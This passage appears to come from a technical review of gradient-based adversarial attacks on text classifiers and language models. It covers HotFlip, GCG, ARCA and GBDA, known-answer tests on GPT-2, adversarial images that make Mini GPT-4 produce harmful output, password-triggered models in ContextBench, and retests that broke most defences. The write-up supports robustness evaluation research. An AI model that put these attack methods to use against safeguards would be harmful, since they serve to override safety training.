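Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, and it fooled the classifier on 98.16% of articles. After adversarial training on HotFlip's own replacements, it still succeeded on 69.32%. Training with noise added to the character vectors helped less and left a success rate of 87.43%, perhaps because the noisy vectors matched no real text.

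The attack did far worse on a classifier that read whole words to judge whether film reviews were positive. Replacing "good" with "bad" should change the answer, so the attack could only replace a word with one that had a similar vector and the same part of speech, among other restrictions. It found adversarial examples with one or two replacements for 2% of the correctly classified reviews. The restrictions may explain much of this low success rate, so it doesn't show that the gradient was misleading.

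### When the estimate ranks replacements wrongly

In the example with two-number vectors, let a and b be the changes to the first and second numbers, and suppose the loss actually changes by

2a + b − 1.5a².

The gradient at the current token is (2, 1), as before. The estimate leaves out the last term, which is small for a short jump but large for a long one.

| Replacement | Jump (e′ − e) | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
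|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | +4 | −2 |
| B | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.8 | +0.74 |

The estimate ranks A far above B, but A lowers the loss and B raises it. FGSM failed in the same way when it stepped past the peak of a curved loss. The attacker could take smaller steps in that case, but not in this one, because no token lies between the original and A.

*GlitchMiner* (2024) searches only tokens close to the current one, where the approximation is most accurate. This would exclude A, but also distant tokens that might work. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used search from 2023, uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random selection from that list and keeps the best result.

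The search takes a lot of compute because it runs the model on every candidate. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which tries to recover the text behind a known output, used GCG with 700 steps and 700 candidates per step, or about 490,000 forward passes. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' hardest PGD test on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps.

Cardoso and colleagues measured how good the shortlist is while looking for short texts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, rather than attacking a model. Among tokens on the shortlist, those with the best estimates were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than those further down, but their improvements tended to be larger. When the researchers drew replacements from the model's own predictions instead, many of those that helped had poor estimates. The gradient therefore carries some information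 about which token to choose, but it is also very noisy.

A search that used no gradients did nearly as well as GCG, which reached a higher activation on 56.4% of the 486 features. GCG's results varied between runs from the same starting text, typically by 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. PGD runs on images, by contrast, ended at similar losses, so a text search may need many more restarts than an image attack.

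### Tests with a known answer

Because tokens come from a fixed list, evaluators can try every permitted change if there are few enough, and so measure the true robust accuracy. This is rarely possible for images. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) did this for text classifiers. In one setting, accuracy was 79.9% on unaltered text, 69.7% under HotFlip and 57.7% when the test covered every permitted change. HotFlip therefore missed more than half of the inputs on which an attack could succeed. On a classifier of news articles the gap was much smaller, with accuracy of 87.1% under HotFlip and 85.7% under the exhaustive test.

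Nobody can try every input to a language model, since GPT-2 has about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. But an evaluator can search at random for some inputs with an unusual effect, then check whether an attack can find them too. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used this method in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), after two gradient-based attacks on text had given ambiguous results.

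The attacks, ARCA and GBDA, were meant to make models produce toxic words. Against Vicuna, an open model trained to avoid harmful output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. In one of the two set-ups, ARCA succeeded less often against LLaMA, a related model without that training (2%), than against Vicuna (6%), so Vicuna's training could hardly explain the low rates.

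To settle the matter, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2, with harmless target words:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia that nearly always leads to the same next token. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always continues with "Obama".
2. Put every possible sequence of a fixed number of tokens in front of it, or a million random ones if there are too many, and record what the model outputs.
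3. Choose an output that is possible but rare. If the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", the model will probably close the bracket instead of writing "Obama".
4. Ask the attack to find any sequence that produces this output.

Every test case therefore has at least one solution. The researchers fixed the rarity at one sequence in a million and let the attacks control between 2 and 20 tokens. They also repeated the tests with more tokens than the known solution needed, which should make the task easier. The table shows the share of test cases that each method solved.

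| Tokens the attack controls | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because it produced the test cases. But if one random sequence in a million is a solution, a fresh million would still contain at least one about 63% of the time. Random search finding what a gradient attack misses was one of the warning signs from 2018, and here it occurs on a model with no defence.

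Carlini and colleagues credit the idea to Zimmermann and colleagues, who planted adversarial examples in image classifiers. Unlike that test, the text version leaves the model unchanged. Its weakness is that producing one rare word may be harder or easier than what an evaluator wants to test. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they demanded more of the attacks than the attacks' inventors intended.

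### What a failed attack is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has no adversarial input of a certain kind. The evaluator runs an attack that finds such inputs 11.1% of the time when they exist, and it fails. It would certainly have failed if there were none, and it had an 88.9% chance of failing if there were some. The probability that there are none rises to

1 / (1 + 0.889) ≈ 53%.

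If an attack found 99% of existing solutions, the same failure would raise the probability to 99%. The text attack is much weaker, so its failure should barely change anyone's opinion of the model. The exact figure depends on how closely the attack's success rate on other models matches its rate on GPT-2's test cases, but Carlini and colleagues expected the attacks to do no better on models that are harder to attack.

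### The same models with images as input

Carlini and colleagues also attacked open models that accept pictures. In these models, an image network turns the picture into the kind of vectors that the language model normally receives for tokens. The whole calculation is differentiable, so PGD can follow the gradient from the output back to the pixels. The attack succeeded every time on all four versions they tested. This shows that the search worked, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy for a fixed budget, because they set no meaningful limit on the size of the change.

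One of the image models, Mini GPT-4, was built around Vicuna, which had mostly withstood the text attacks. Adversarial pictures still made Mini GPT-4 produce harmful output, so Vicuna's training hadn't made it robust to every sequence of vectors. But the vectors from an adversarial picture need not be close to those of any token, so Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that a better text attack might also work.

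### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, pointed out that a standard check for images, running the attack with no limit on how much it can change the input, doesn't carry over to text. Attacks on language models usually have no such limit to begin with, yet the automated ones still fail often, even on undefended models. The check would therefore flag nearly every evaluation as faulty without showing where the fault lies.

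Deciding whether an attack has succeeded is also harder for language models. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but evaluators often use another language model to judge whether a text is harmful, and the result may depend on which model they use. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend narrower tests with a known solution, such as extracting a key from a model trained to withhold it unless the input contains a hidden trigger.

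*ContextBench* (2025) includes tests of this kind. Some of its models change their behaviour when the input contains a secret password, and a search earns partial credit for finding part of it. In a harder task, a judge model had to tell the trigger found by the search from three real ones. It apparently did so every time, and the paper concludes that either the task was too difficult for its methods or the measure was too strict. A hidden password may also be an unfair target, because the loss may not fall as the search gets closer to it.

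Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe searches over text as close to random. They note that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, whereas algorithms clearly outperform people at attacking image classifiers. Others reply that newer language models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the worst ones and doubt that current methods can measure it.

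Schwinn and colleagues predicted in 2025 that large retests like those of 2018 and 2020 were unlikely for language models, because the attacks cost too much. Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and reached rates above 90% against most of them. The results suggest that the original low rates mostly reflected weak attacks, as Carlini and colleagues had suspected in 2023. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend gradient-free ones.

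### Is this gradient masking?

Language models fit the broad description of gradient masking, since adversarial inputs exist and the gradient often doesn't lead to them. But no defence causes the problem, so the term "obfuscated gradients" doesn't apply. The gradient also correctly describes the effect of small changes to the token vectors, but an attacker can't make those changes because the input changes only in whole tokens.

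PGD reduces an undefended image classifier to almost 0% accuracy, so if it fails on a defended one, the defence must be responsible, whether it works or only hides the gradient. A text attack, however, may fail even on an undefended model, so an evaluator who reports only the result on the defended model can't tell how much of the apparent robustness was there before the defence was added.

An attacker can get around rounding or JPEG compression by leaving that step out when computing the gradient, because the step's output stays close to its input. This doesn't work reliably for language models, because leaving out the restriction to tokens gives an adversarial sequence of vectors, and the nearest real text may affect the model quite differently. Some of these sequences have no counterpart in text, so the input format hides some attacks but removes others, just as rounding protected the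 100-input classifier against very small changes.

The gradient can still be useful when inputs change only in whole tokens, as HotFlip's success against the news classifier shows. That classifier had a small alphabet, and any wrong topic counted as a success, whereas the GPT-2 tests involved tens of thousands of tokens and required one particular rare output. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a text attack is weak or strong, and has to measure its strength on the model and task in question, using cases with a known solution.
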